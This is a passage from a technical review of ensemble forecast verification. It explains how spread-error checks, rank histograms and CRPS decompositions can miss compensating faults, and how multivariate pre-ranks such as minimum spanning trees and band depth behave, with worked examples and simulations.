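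Even a proper score depends on the test set. For the wet-trained model, the threshold-weighted CRPS was 0.63 dBZ on the uniform test set and 3.91 dBZ on the wet-biased one, mostly because the wet-biased set had more rain and so allowed larger errors. Raising the guidance scale to 4 worsened the score on the uniform set to 0.92 dBZ but improved it on the wet-biased set to 3.45 dBZ. A score that keeps the forecast's units can therefore still lead to choosing the wrong guidance scale.

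A pooled distance in physical units can also give a good score to a forecast that has about the right mix of rain rates but at the wrong times and places. An example appears in *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts*, by Lima, Koukoula and colleagues (2026). They added local detail to coarse forecasts of two Swiss storms, up to three weeks ahead. They then pooled all members, times and places, computed the area metric in millimetres per hour, and converted it to a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than average summer rainfall. For the 2021 storm at two weeks ahead, a diffusion model driven by a single coarse forecast scored 0.85, the best result of all. But its skill score for the CRPS, which compares each forecast with its own outcome, was −0.16, and its members' spread was only a fifth of what it should have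 been given the size of the errors.

Lima and colleagues' best results for spread also need careful interpretation. A physics-based model had almost exactly the right spread for the 2018 storm, with ratios of spread to error of 0.98 and 1.04 at one and three weeks ahead. But it had only three members, which they drove with the driest, middle and wettest of 50 coarse forecasts, so the spread was wide by design. They also chose both storms for being extreme, so even a calibrated forecast issued three weeks earlier would probably have looked too dry.

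## Canadian weather ensembles: flat histograms from unreliable forecasts

For the Swiss storms, Lima and colleagues judged an ensemble's width by its ratio of spread to error. Weather centres routinely tune their ensembles with this comparison, and a rank histogram is often the only other check. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, show that an ensemble can pass both checks even though its values vary far too much over the long run. They found a likely case in forecasts from Environment and Climate Change Canada, where they both work. A pooled distance detects this fault easily, but it misses other faults that a rank histogram detects.

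### Comparing spread with error

If an ensemble has the right width, the outcome should lie about as far from the ensemble mean as a typical member does. Let S² be the variance among the n members, with n − 1 in the denominator, averaged over all forecasts. Let MSE be the mean squared error of the ensemble mean. For a reliable ensemble, the expected values satisfy

$$\mathrm{E}[\mathrm{MSE}]=\frac{n+1}{n}\,\mathrm{E}[S^2]$$

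The factor allows for the chance error in the mean of a few members. It is 1.25 for four members and 1.02 for 50. Leutbecher, in *Diagnosis of Ensemble Forecasting Systems*, recommends including it for ensembles of up to about 20 members. The spread-error difference is

$$\delta=\frac{n+1}{n}S^2-\mathrm{MSE}$$

Forecasters usually interpret a positive value as over-dispersion and a negative one as under-dispersion. If the observations have a known error variance, they first subtract that variance from the MSE.

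The ten invented days with a four-member ensemble show how this can go wrong. The average variance among the members is 4.99, which the factor of 1.25 raises to 6.24. The mean squared error is 6.41, so spread and error nearly match. But the forecasts are 1.6 °C too high on average, which accounts for 2.6 of the mean squared error. Without the bias, the error variance is about 4.2, and the ensemble looks too wide. Leutbecher advises correcting the bias first, though he notes that many evaluators apply the check to uncorrected forecasts.

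### Three biases in one number

Dirkson and Buehner define reliability as exchangeability: swapping the truth with any ensemble member would leave the joint distribution of all the values unchanged. For means, variances and covariances, this requires three conditions:

- A member has the same long-run mean as the truth, μₓ = μ_y.
- A member has the same long-run variance as the truth, σₓ² = σ_y².
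- Two members have the same covariance with each other as a member has with the truth, cₓₓ = cₓ_y.

The long-run variance is the variance of one member's values over all the days in the archive, not the variance among the members on a single day. The conditions on the mean and variance are part of marginal calibration. The third condition, on the covariances, can also be stated with correlations. If the variances are equal, the covariances are equal when the correlation r between two members equals the correlation R between a member and the truth.

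The expected variance among the members is σₓ² − cₓₓ, because whatever the members have in common does not separate them. The ensemble mean has a long-run variance of cₓₓ + (σₓ² − cₓₓ)/n and a covariance of cₓ_y with the truth. Its expected squared error is therefore

$$\mathrm{E}[\mathrm{MSE}]=\frac{\sigma_x^2-c_{xx}}{n}+c_{xx}+\sigma_y^2-2c_{xy}+(\mu_x-\mu_y)^2$$

Subtracting this from (n + 1)/n times the expected variance removes the terms that depend on n and leaves

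$$\mathrm{E}[\delta]=(\sigma_x^2-\sigma_y^2)-2(c_{xx}-c_{xy})-(\mu_x-\mu_y)^2$$

Each term is zero for a reliable ensemble. But δ can also be zero when the ensemble violates two or all three conditions, if the terms cancel.

Dirkson and Buehner simulated three such cases, each with 50 members and 100,000 forecasts. All the values were jointly normal, and the truth had mean 0 and variance 1. In one simulation, the members had a mean of −0.3 and a variance of 1.09. The excess variance of 0.09 equals the squared bias, so the spread-error difference was zero. The rank histogram still showed both faults, with a slope from the bias and a dome from the over-dispersion. The Reliability Budget, a version of the spread-error check that removes the bias, also indicated over-dispersion. Dirkson and Buehner suggest that a real ensemble could end up like this if its developers widened it to compensate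 for a bias.

### A variance of 4 where the truth has 1

In the next simulation, the members had the right mean, but their long-run variance was 4, which is 3 more than the truth's. The covariance between two members was 3.3, which is 1.5 more than the covariance of 1.8 between a member and the truth. Twice this excess covariance is 3, so it cancels the excess variance. The variance among the members therefore matched the squared error of the ensemble mean, at 0.7 (apart from the small correction for 50 members). The rank histogram was flat.

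On individual days, the truth's position within the ensemble depends strongly on the ensemble mean. These figures come from the normal distribution and assume a very large ensemble. When the ensemble mean is 2, the members have a standard deviation of 0.84 around it. The truth on such days averages 1.09 and varies around that value by only 0.13, so it falls near the ensemble's 14% quantile. When the ensemble mean is −2, the truth falls near the 86% quantile, and when the mean is close to 0, the truth is close to the median. Over all days, these positions fill the histogram evenly.

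The forecasts thus have two faults. The ensemble mean exaggerates every departure from normal, which accounts for 0.68 of the total squared error of 0.70. The members are also spread far more widely than the remaining uncertainty warrants. The exaggeration alone would make the histogram U-shaped, and the excess spread alone would make it dome-shaped. Here the two effects cancel exactly, so the histogram is flat.

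A larger sample or a more sensitive test of flatness would not reveal that the forecasts are unreliable. The rank of the truth depends only on the differences between the truth and the members. In this simulation, each difference has a variance of 4 + 1 − 2 × 1.8 = 1.4, and any two differences have a covariance of 3.3 + 1 − 2 × 1.8 = 0.7. A reliable ensemble with a variance of 0.7 among its members has the same variance and covariance. For normal distributions without bias, these two values determine the joint distribution of the differences, so the histogram is flat for any number of members, just as it is for the reliable ensemble.

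This balance is possible for many different variances. If the truth has variance 1, it occurs whenever

$$r=\frac{R}{\sigma_x}+\frac12\left(1-\frac{1}{\sigma_x^2}\right)$$

Dirkson and Buehner varied the members' long-run standard deviation from a quarter to four times the true value. They fixed R at 0.8 and varied r by up to 0.15 above or below it. The spread-error difference was close to zero and the chi-square statistic of the rank histogram was at its lowest along the whole curve that this equation describes, even though only one point on the curve corresponds to a reliable ensemble.

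A reliability diagram, which plots how often an event occurred against its forecast probability, did reveal the fault. With a variance of 4, the members exceed the truth's 95% quantile about 21% of the time instead of 5%, so the ensemble predicts extremes far too often.

The third simulation had the opposite fault. The members' long-run variance was only 0.6, and the variance among them and the squared error were both about 0.10. The histogram was flat again, but on unusual days the truth was consistently among the most extreme members. The members exceeded the truth's 95% quantile only 1.7% of the time, so this ensemble would give too little warning of extremes.

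### Why a distance-based component misses the fault

Hersbach (2000) proposed dividing the average CRPS of an ensemble into a reliability component and a remainder, the potential CRPS. The reliability component resembles a rank histogram but also accounts for the distances between members.

For example, on the second of the ten days, the members were 19, 21, 22 and 25 °C, and the observation was 20.5 °C. Between 19 and 21 °C, the forecast's cumulative probability is 0.25. The 1.5 °C of this gap below the observation adds 1.5 × 0.25² to the CRPS, and the 0.5 °C above it adds 0.5 × 0.75², for a total of 0.375 °C. The other two gaps add 0.25 and 0.1875 °C, so the CRPS is 0.81 °C.

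For the gap above the i-th member, let αᵢ be the length below the observation and βᵢ the length above it, both averaged over all forecasts. If the ensemble is reliable, the share βᵢ/(αᵢ + βᵢ) should equal the forecast probability i/n. The reliability component adds up the squared discrepancies, weighted by the average width of each gap:

$$\mathrm{Reli}=\sum_i(\alpha_i+\beta_i)\left(\frac{\beta_i}{\alpha_i+\beta_i}-\frac{i}{n}\right)^2$$

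The regions beyond the lowest and highest members need a separate rule. Leutbecher (2016) points out in *Ensemble Verification II* that the component is related to the rank histogram but not identical to it.

The lengths α and β depend only on the differences between the members and the truth. In the simulation with a variance of 4, those differences have the same distribution as for a reliable ensemble, so the component is zero. Keeping the units doesn't help, because the method averages the lengths over warm and cold days before testing for a discrepancy.

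The fault lies in Hersbach's method, not in the CRPS itself. The expected CRPS of the uncorrected forecasts is 0.47, and rescaling the ensemble mean and narrowing the ensemble would reduce it to 0.08. Hersbach's method counts the entire 0.47 as potential CRPS, as if recalibration could not reduce it.

In *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023), Arnold, Walz and colleagues criticise Hersbach's method because it lacks a theoretical basis and can produce negative components. They also reject an alternative by Candille and Talagrand, which groups identical forecasts and compares each group with its outcomes, because nearly every group of real forecasts would hold a single outcome. The "corrected" forecast would then be that outcome, so the whole score would count as miscalibration.

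Their own method uses isotonic distributional regression, which Allen and colleagues later applied to intervals. The regression assumes that higher forecasts go with higher outcomes, which is true in the simulation. For a large archive, the method would give an uncertainty of 0.56, a discrimination of 0.49 and a miscalibration of 0.40. This decomposition shows that the forecasts contain excellent information but are badly scaled.

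### Five-day temperature forecasts over North America

To test whether the same balance occurs in practice, Dirkson and Buehner examined the Canadian Global Ensemble Prediction System, which has 20 members on a grid of about 25 km. They used five-day forecasts of temperature at the 925 hPa pressure level, roughly 750 metres above sea level, for 12 July to 12 September over North America. In place of the truth, they used the analysis from Canada's global single-forecast system, an estimate of the actual weather that combines observations with a model.

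In a large area of the southeastern United States, the forecasts' long-run variance was mostly well above that of the analysis. Twice the excess covariance was about as large as this difference, so the Reliability Budget did not differ significantly from zero. A forecaster would have concluded that the spread was nearly perfect. The same thing happened off the coast of British Columbia and in parts of Canada west of Greenland.

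The forecasts for the southeastern area were also too warm on average, which gave the rank histogram a slope. Removing the average bias at each grid point made the histogram approximately flat, but the corrected forecasts still predicted temperatures above the 95% quantile too often. As in the simulation, the analysis at one location often fell among the members closest to normal when the ensemble mean was far from normal.

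The evidence is limited, since two months of daily forecasts contain only a few independent weather situations and the authors chose the area because the two terms balanced there. The analysis comes from the same centre as the forecasts and may share some of their errors. But excess variance and excess covariance generally had the same sign across the map, and the authors report similar results for other regions, heights and variables, so partial cancellation may be common. The authors have no firm explanation, but suggest that the starting conditions keep the members' covariance close to their variance early in the forecast.

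The fault is probably milder than in the simulation, because r mostly exceeded R in this area, whereas it was lower than R in the simulation. For example, if the members' long-run variance is 1.44, R is 0.6 and r is 0.65, spread and error are both 0.50, but a full correction would narrow the ensemble by only 5% and lower the CRPS by about 5%. Most of the correction would be to pull the ensemble mean about a quarter of the way back towards normal. Users interested in ordinary temperatures might hardly notice the error, but it would matter to those who issue heat warnings, since members would exceed the truth's 95% quantile 8.5% of the time.

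### What a pooled distance adds and what it misses

For the simulation with a variance of 4, a pooled comparison is between a normal distribution with standard deviation 2 and one with standard deviation 1. The area metric is 0.80, all of it in the plus dispersion component. It therefore detects the fault that the spread-error comparison, the rank histogram and Hersbach's component did not detect.

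The reverse can also happen. Suppose that the members and the truth are all normal with mean 0 and variance 1, but the correlation between members, r, is 0.5 and the correlation between a member and the truth, R, is 0.65. The two pools have the same distribution, so every distance between them is zero. For a large ensemble, however, the variance among the members is 0.5 and the mean squared error of the ensemble mean is only 0.2. The rank histogram is clearly domed, with 31% of outcomes in the two middle tenths together and 2% in each outer tenth, so the central 80% interval contains 96% of outcomes.

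The table compares five unbiased ensembles whose members and truth are jointly normal. The truth always has variance 1, and the figures assume a very large ensemble. The last column gives the factor by which a full correction would multiply the members' distances from their mean, after rescaling the mean.

| Long-run variance of a member | r | R | Variance among members | Squared error of mean | Rank histogram | Pooled area metric | Factor for spread |
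|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.825 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Flat | 0.80 wider | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Flat | 0.18 narrower | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.00 | U | 0.80 wider | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Dome | 0 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | U | 0 | 1.66 |

The sign of the pooled result doesn't reliably show how to correct individual forecasts. The ensemble with a variance of 0.6 is too narrow in the pool, but its members should move closer together. Its pool is narrow because the ensemble means vary too little from day to day, and a full correction would stretch those means by 40%.

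For unbiased normal forecasts, the two checks together are sufficient. A pooled distance of zero means the long-run variances are equal. If the rank histogram is also flat, the covariances must be equal too, and all three conditions hold. For other distributions, the two checks are not guaranteed to be sufficient. Even with normal distributions, opposite faults at different places or in different seasons can cancel if the evaluator combines the data.

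Marzban, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms*, give a real example of faults that a pooled distance would largely miss. They studied two-day forecasts of temperature and wind speed from a ten-member ensemble at 90 American weather stations between 1987 and 2005. Rescaling each member to have the same mean and variance as the observations removed two of the main sources of pooled distance, but all 90 rank histograms were still U-shaped. Members of real ensembles often resemble each other more than they resemble the truth, as in the last row of the table. Errors in the observations could also have contributed to the U-shape.

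To compare the pools, Marzban and colleagues plotted the differences between matching quantiles of each member and the observations, the same differences that the area metric averages. At the Los Angeles station, most members' temperatures varied more than the observed ones over the long run, while the rank histogram showed slight signs that the ensemble was too narrow. The third row of the table shows a similar case, in which the two checks give opposite results.

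### Sorting the forecasts by situation

Long before the Canadian study, Hamill showed in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* that mixing forecasts with different errors can produce a flat histogram. Gneiting and colleagues adapted his example to their simulation, in which the true distribution each day has variance 1 around a known mean. A master forecaster assigns each day at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are 0.5 too high, another's are 0.5 too low, and the third's have the right mean but a variance of 1.69.

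Together, the first two students' biased forecasts produce a U-shaped PIT histogram, and the third's overly wide forecasts produce a dome-shaped one, so the combined histogram is almost flat. In the long run, the share of PIT values below any level differs from that level by at most 0.0032. In 10,000 simulated days, the 90% intervals contained 89.5% of outcomes, even though none of the three students ever issued a correct distribution. The average CRPS was 0.61, compared with 0.56 for the ideal forecaster.

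A pooled comparison reveals this mixture. In a table by Gneiting, 90% of the pooled forecast values lie between −2.59 and 2.64, and 90% of the outcomes lie between −2.37 and 2.31. The area metric between the two long-run distributions is about 0.11, and all of it is excess dispersion. As with the mean-biased forecaster, some of that excess comes from opposite biases rather than from forecasts that are too wide.

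Another remedy is to sort the forecasts into groups and draw a rank histogram for each. *Rank histograms of stratified Monte-Carlo ensembles* (Siegert, Bröcker and Kantz, 2012) studies this method in detail. If an evaluator could separate Hamill's three students, their faults would be obvious. In the simulation with a variance of 4, dividing the days by whether the ensemble mean is above or below normal is enough to reveal the fault. About 95% of outcomes fall below the ensemble median when the mean is above normal, and about 95% fall above it when the mean is below normal.

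Forecasts have to be grouped in a way that suits the fault being looked for. Leutbecher describes a check that sorts forecasts by the variance among their members, divides them into 20 equal groups and compares spread with error in each. This shows whether an ensemble's spread separates predictable days from unpredictable ones. In winter 2008–09, the European, British and American centres' one-day forecasts of the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface had too much spread when their spread was large and too little when it was small. The Canadian ensemble was the most reliable by this measure, but its ensemble mean had the largest errors, and the European ensemble had the best CRPS.

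Sorting by spread would not reveal the fault in the simulation with a variance of 4, because the members' distances from each other and from the truth have the same statistics as in a reliable ensemble. Every group would therefore look reliable. Sorting by the ensemble mean does reveal the fault, because the mean also depends on how far the day is from normal.

Sorting by ensemble mean can introduce errors. The mean of a small ensemble is sometimes high because several members are high by chance. The truth doesn't share that chance error, so even a reliable ensemble will look too high on the days with the highest means. The effect is slight with 50 members and good predictability. The evaluator can avoid it by sorting on something independent of the members' random differences, such as the weather on the day the forecast was issued.

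Sorting by the outcome is worse, for the same reason that picking out epidemic peaks misleads. Leutbecher gives an extreme example with 10,000 outcomes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Alice always issues that distribution, while Bob always issues one with mean 4. Alice's average CRPS is 0.56 and Bob's is 3.53. For the ten largest outcomes alone, Bob scores better, with 0.46 to Alice's 2.70.

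Smaller groups also make chance fluctuations larger, and consecutive forecasts often have similar errors. *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (2018) develops a test of flatness that allows for correlated ranks. In one of its examples, the correction hardly changed the result, but according to the paper, this depends on the forecasts.

### Three statistics in place of one

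Dirkson and Buehner recommend testing the three conditions directly. Their diagnostic is a set of three differences, calculated at each location and lead time: the differences in long-run mean and long-run variance, and the difference between the correlations r and R. If the reference is observations, the evaluator first removes the observation error from the variance and from R. The first two differences describe the forecasts' climate, and the third describes predictability.

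For the simulation with a variance of 4, the differences are 0, +3 and −0.075. For the ensemble whose pooled distance was zero, they are 0, 0 and −0.15. The diagnostic never adds these differences together, so the two faults cannot offset each other.

The paper also argues that "under-dispersion" is ill-defined when the long-run variance is wrong. Its example is the ensemble in the third row of the table, which Marzban and colleagues and the meteorologist Daniel Wilks had studied earlier. The ensemble looks too narrow by both standard checks. Its rank histogram is U-shaped, and the variance among its members is only 0.4, while the squared error of their mean is 1.0. Wilks therefore called it under-dispersed. But r equals R, so its only fault is its scale. Halving every value makes the ensemble perfectly reliable, even though this narrows it further, reducing the variance among its members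 from 0.4 to 0.1.

A developer who trusted the checks might instead add random noise with a variance of 0.6 to every member. Spread would then match error, and the histogram would be flat. But the long-run variance, already four times too large, would rise from 4 to 4.6, while r would fall to 0.78 and R to 0.84.

To see how general this is, Dirkson and Buehner used a correction that multiplies the ensemble mean by one factor and the members' distances from it by another. For a large unbiased ensemble, the factors are

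$$a=\frac{c_{xy}}{c_{xx}},\qquad b^2=\frac{\sigma_y^2-c_{xy}^2/c_{xx}}{\sigma_x^2-c_{xx}}$$

The factor a scales the ensemble mean so that it best predicts the truth, and b adjusts the spread to match the remaining uncertainty. The authors calculated b for a wide range of variances at high, moderate and low predictability. Whenever spread exceeded error, the correction narrowed the ensemble, so they consider "over-dispersion" a generally accurate label for this case, though the mean may need rescaling too. When spread was smaller than error, the correction sometimes widened the ensemble and sometimes narrowed it.

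### What defenders of the usual checks can answer

The disagreement is partly about which correction the developer intends to make. The third ensemble in the table is too narrow for the errors of its mean as issued. If the developer can't or won't rescale the mean, widening is the right response, because adding noise lowers the expected CRPS from 0.59 to 0.56. Halving every value instead lowers it to 0.18, so a developer who widens the ensemble because it is labelled "under-dispersed" gets a small improvement and misses a much larger one. Dirkson and Buehner call the widened forecasts worse, which is true of their long-run variance but not of their CRPS.

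In an earlier version of their paper, Marzban and colleagues recommended abandoning the rank histogram because correlations distort it. They withdrew this advice in the later version, crediting Wilks with showing that the histogram correctly assesses the ensemble's dispersion even when the members are correlated. They write that their mistake was using the histogram to judge long-run variance, and they now recommend using both the histogram and a comparison of quantiles.

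Specialists have long treated the usual checks as necessary but not sufficient. *On reliability analysis of multi-categorical forecasts* (Bröcker, 2008) made this point about flat rank histograms, and Gneiting and colleagues recommended a separate check of the pooled forecasts. Leutbecher tells developers to examine the mean and variance of the model's climate as well as the ensemble's spread. In his example from the European centre, an early method of adding random disturbances to the model improved the probabilistic forecasts but made rainfall of more than 30 mm in six hours about three times as frequent in the tropics as in the undisturbed model, a problem that checks of spread and skill alone would have missed. A revised method produced spread more effectively and with far fewer of these heavy rainfalls.

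A proper score is another safeguard. Leutbecher and Haiden, in *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill*, divide changes in the CRPS into effects of the bias, the error variance of the ensemble mean and the ratio of spread to error. For the ensemble with a variance of 4, this breakdown would correctly point to the errors of the mean but would not show that simple rescaling could remove most of them.

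The three-statistic diagnostic uses only means, variances and correlations, so it can miss errors in skewness or in the tails, some of which a rank histogram would reveal. It also assumes that the three differences stay constant over the evaluation period. If a model varies too much in early summer and too little in late summer, the variance difference can average out to zero.

Dirkson and Buehner's practical objection remains, because they cite several operational centres that tune their ensembles using spread and error alone. Developers of newer AI models also target spread. In *Xaurora*, Walt, Kofinas and colleagues (2026) turn a single-forecast model into an ensemble model and then adjust its output to balance the dispersion. They report that this also improves the probabilistic scores, which is better evidence than a matching spread alone. Comparing the members' long-run variance with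 that of the observed weather would show whether the adjustment had corrected the ensemble or only balanced one error against another.

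## Weather maps: ranking by distance when a forecast has many values

A weather map contains thousands of values, and a forecast can have the right distribution at every point but misrepresent how the values vary together. Suppose the temperatures in two towns each have a standard deviation of 1 °C and a correlation of 0.8. An ensemble that treats the towns as independent can pass every check at each town. But the average of the two temperatures, which matters for regional heating demand, has a standard deviation of 0.95 °C in reality and only 0.71 °C in the ensemble, so the forecast of the average is too narrow. The difference between the two temperatures has a standard deviation of 0.63 °C in reality and 1.41 °C in the ensemble, so the forecast of the difference is too wide.

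Pooling the ranks from all grid points, as Camilletti and colleagues did for Italian rainfall, can't reveal this fault because each rank describes a single point. *Extending the Limits of Ensemble Forecast Verification with the Minimum Spanning Tree* (Smith and Hansen, 2004) adds that pooled ranks are hard to interpret because neighbouring points share their errors, so nobody knows how flat the histogram should be.

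Ranking whole maps would avoid the problem, but maps have no natural order. A map with 12 °C in one town and 20 °C in the other is neither higher nor lower than one with 15 °C and 17 °C. Week-long series of temperatures have no natural order either.

### Reducing each map to one number

Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz (2013), in *Assessing the Calibration of High-Dimensional Ensemble Forecasts Using Rank Histograms*, describe a general recipe with two steps:

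1. Reduce the observed map and each member to a single number, the pre-rank.
2. Rank the observation's number among those of the members, breaking ties at random, and collect these ranks in an ordinary rank histogram.

A map's pre-rank may depend on the other maps too, provided that the calculation treats the observation exactly like an ensemble member. A calibrated forecast then gives a flat histogram, as in one dimension. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, stress that this leaves almost complete freedom in choosing the pre-rank. However, a flat histogram shows only that the forecast is calibrated for the chosen pre-rank.

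### The minimum spanning tree

Smith and Hansen base their pre-rank on distance. They treat each map as a point in a space with one dimension per value, so a forecast for two towns is a point in a plane. The minimum spanning tree of a set of points is the shortest network of straight lines between points that connects them all. The pre-rank of a map is the length of the minimum spanning tree of the other maps.

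Suppose four members forecast (17, 15), (20, 16), (21, 19) and (18, 18) °C for two towns. The table gives the tree lengths for two possible observations, one warmer than every member and one in the middle.

| Point left out | Tree length if (24, 23) is observed | Tree length if (19, 17) is observed |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Member (17, 15) | 11.0 | 5.7 |
| Member (20, 16) | 11.3 | 7.1 |
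| Member (21, 19) | 13.8 | 5.7 |
| Member (18, 18) | 11.3 | 7.1 |

Leaving out the warm observation removes the long branch that leads to it, so its tree is the shortest and it gets rank 1. The central observation works as a junction, and without it the tree is longest, so it gets rank 5. Observations far from the ensemble therefore fill the low ranks. (Allen and colleagues describe the pre-rank as the inverse of the length, which would reverse the histogram.)

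An observation of (14, 11) would be as far from the ensemble as (24, 23), but on the cold side. The tree lengths would be the same five numbers, so the observation would again get rank 1. If the forecasts are always too cold, the observation is an outlier on the warm side, whereas if they are too narrow, it is an outlier in a different direction each day. The histogram can't distinguish bias from under-dispersion because the tree measures only how far away the observation is, not in which direction.

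Wilks (2004), in *The minimum spanning tree (MST) histogram as a verification tool*, identified this weakness and also noted that variables with a small variance hardly affect the lengths. He removes the average bias and rescales the variables before building the trees, so any low ranks that remain can't come from a constant bias. Hansen, Gombos and colleagues (2007) found that ensemble faults were easiest to see with the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for variances and correlations, as long as the ensemble had more members than dimensions. Nearly all weather maps have at least as many dimensions as the ensemble has members, so the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse and the distance can't be computed in the usual way.

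The tree does detect errors that separate checks of each coordinate miss. In one of Smith and Hansen's experiments, the observation's two coordinates each had the right distribution but were independent of each other, whereas the members' coordinates were dependent. Separate rank histograms for the coordinates would be flat, but the tree histogram wasn't.

Smith and Hansen also applied the tree histogram to 196 European weather centre forecasts of the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface over the Northern Hemisphere. Each forecast had 51 members, and each map had 69,173 values. An ordinary rank histogram for one location gave no clear evidence against the ensemble, at least at longer lead times. The tree histogram showed that the ensemble was unreliable after one day, and after ten days the verifying map lay systematically far from the members. The tree histogram doesn't show whether bias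 or a lack of spread was responsible. Smith and Hansen caution against demanding a flat tree histogram, because only a perfect model with a perfect ensemble could produce one.

### Average ranks and band depth

Thorarinsdottir and colleagues proposed two pre-ranks that use ranks instead of distances. Let r_j be a map's rank at place j among the K members and the observation, and let d be the number of places. The average rank and the band depth (without a constant that doesn't affect the order) are

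$$\rho_{\text{average}}=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}r_j,\qquad \rho_{\text{depth}}=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}(r_j-1)(K+1-r_j)$$

The band depth multiplies the number of values below the map's value by the number above it, so it is high for a map that stays near the middle of the ensemble. The next table shows all three pre-ranks for the two towns. A range means that the observation ties with members.

| Observation (°C) | Rank by spanning tree | Rank by average rank | Rank by band depth |
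|---|---|---|---|
| (24, 23), warm in both towns | 1 | 5 | 1–2 |
| (14, 11), cold in both towns | 1 | 1 | 1–2 |
| (24, 11), warm in one, cold in the other | 1 | 2–4 | 1 |
| (19, 17), central | 5 | 2–4 | 5 |

Only the average rank distinguishes warm from cold, but it puts the third observation in the middle because the two errors cancel. Band depth gives much the same results as the tree. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and point out that separate histograms for each place would show the opposite biases.

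### A simulation with known faults

Thorarinsdottir and colleagues simulated observations to see which faults the histograms can distinguish. Each observation had three independent components, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The 19 members had mean 0 or 1 and standard deviation 0.5, 1 or 2 in every component. Each histogram summarised 10,000 forecasts.

| Fault | Average rank histogram | Band depth histogram |
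|---|---|---|
| Mean 1 instead of 0 | Slope | Too many low ranks |
| Standard deviation 0.5 | U | Too many low ranks |
| Standard deviation 2 | Dome | Too many high ranks |

The average rank distinguished bias from both too much and too little spread. Band depth distinguished too much spread from too little, but it gave the same result for bias as for too little spread.

Band depth can also miss a bias when the forecast is too wide. The setting with mean 1 and standard deviation 2 uses the same pair of normal distributions that the one-dimensional decomposition split into shift and spread. If u is the observation's PIT value in one component, u(1 − u) measures how central the observation is. Its average is 0.17 for a calibrated forecast and 0.19 for this pair, so the observation is more central than a typical member despite the bias, and the histogram would suggest only over-dispersion. With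 a mean of about 1.5, the average would be 0.17 again, and the effects of the bias and over-dispersion would largely cancel.

### What happens as the number of values grows

With 5 and 15 components, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues tested only the errors in spread. The average rank histograms looked the same as with three components. The evidence in the band depth histograms became stronger. The tree histograms had nearly the same shape as the band depth histograms.

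Only an older pre-rank, the multivariate rank from *Assessing probabilistic forecasts of multivariate quantities* (2008), lost its power to detect faults as the number of components grew. It counts how many maps in the set are at or below a given map in every component. With five components, only the upper half of its histogram showed a fault. With 15, the histogram was nearly flat even though the members' standard deviation was half or twice the correct value.

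One map is rarely below another everywhere. If two maps are drawn independently from the same distribution and their components are independent, the first has a probability of 1/2 of being below the second in each component. The probability that it is below in all of them is therefore 1/8 for three components, 1/32 for five and 1/32,768 for 15. With 15 components, almost every map has only itself at or below it, so nearly all the pre-ranks tie. Breaking the ties at random then produces a flat histogram whatever is wrong with the forecast. Solving this with a larger ensemble would take tens of thousands of members, which is unrealistic.

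Band depth gains power as the number of components grows, because every component has the same error in spread and averaging over more of them reduces the noise. The power of the average rank stays the same, because averaging reduces the variation of the observation and the members by the same factor. The gain in band depth's power would be smaller for real maps than in the simulation, because neighbouring grid points are strongly correlated.

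### Wrong correlations can look like wrong spread

In another simulation, every component had the right distribution, and only the correlation between successive times was wrong. The average rank histogram was U-shaped when the forecast correlations faded too quickly and dome-shaped when they faded too slowly. These shapes match those produced by under-dispersion and over-dispersion because, as in the example of the two towns, correlations that are too weak make the distribution of the average too narrow.

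The spanning tree gave the clearest signal in this simulation, but no pre-rank was best in every case. When the observed correlations oscillated around the forecast ones, the errors cancelled in the average rank and left its histogram flat, but the tree detected them very well. When the observations had much stronger correlations at long intervals, the tree histogram was almost flat and the average rank gave the clearest signal. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues therefore recommend first checking each component separately, then using several pre-ranks.

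Their forecasts for Berlin's Tegel airport show why the first step matters. The European centre's 50-member ensemble predicted temperatures at 12 lead times, from 6 to 72 hours ahead, and was too cold and too narrow at all of them. The researchers corrected the bias and spread separately at each lead time, which made the individual histograms nearly flat over 823 days. But when they added random errors independently at each lead time, the average rank histogram was U-shaped. Someone who saw only this histogram might have widened the forecasts, but the cause was the missing correlations between lead times. Copying the order of the original members, so that a member that was warm at one lead time tended to stay warm at the next, improved the result considerably. Drawing the errors for all 12 lead times together, from a normal distribution with the correlations of past errors, brought the histograms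 close to flat.

### Separate numbers for location, scale and dependence

Allen and colleagues argue that a pre-rank meant to capture everything produces histograms that are hard to interpret. They prefer several simple pre-ranks, each computed from one map alone. The location pre-rank is the average of the map's values, x̄. The scale pre-rank is their variance around that average, s². For dependence, they compare values that are h steps apart:

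$$\rho_{\text{dep}}=-\frac{1}{s^2}\cdot\frac{1}{2(d-h)}\sum_{j=1}^{d-h}(x_j-x_{j+h})^2$$

A row of temperatures of 10, 12, 14 and 16 °C has a location of 13, a scale of 5 and a dependence between neighbouring values of −0.4. Reordering them as 14, 10, 16, 12 leaves location and scale unchanged but lowers dependence to −2.27, because neighbours now differ much more.

"Scale" here means the variation across a single map, not the spread of the ensemble. If all values have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the expected scale is proportional to σ²(1 − ρ). If the true correlation is 0.5, an ensemble with a correlation of 0.75 and twice the true variance therefore has the correct expected scale. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that errors in spread and errors in dependence are hard to separate using a single observed map. Dividing by s² makes the dependence pre-rank less sensitive to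 spread, but the scale pre-rank responds to both spread and dependence.

Their simulations confirmed this. With ten values per map, the location pre-rank showed the direction of a bias, and the other two pre-ranks were insensitive to it. On grids of 30 by 30 points, the scale pre-rank was very sensitive to errors in variance and in dependence.

### Wind maps over central Europe

Allen and colleagues then tested five-day forecasts of wind speed from the European centre. Each of the 11 members was a map of 1,056 grid points about 25 km apart. The observations came from the ERA5 reanalysis. Five years of forecasts provided 1,045 test cases.

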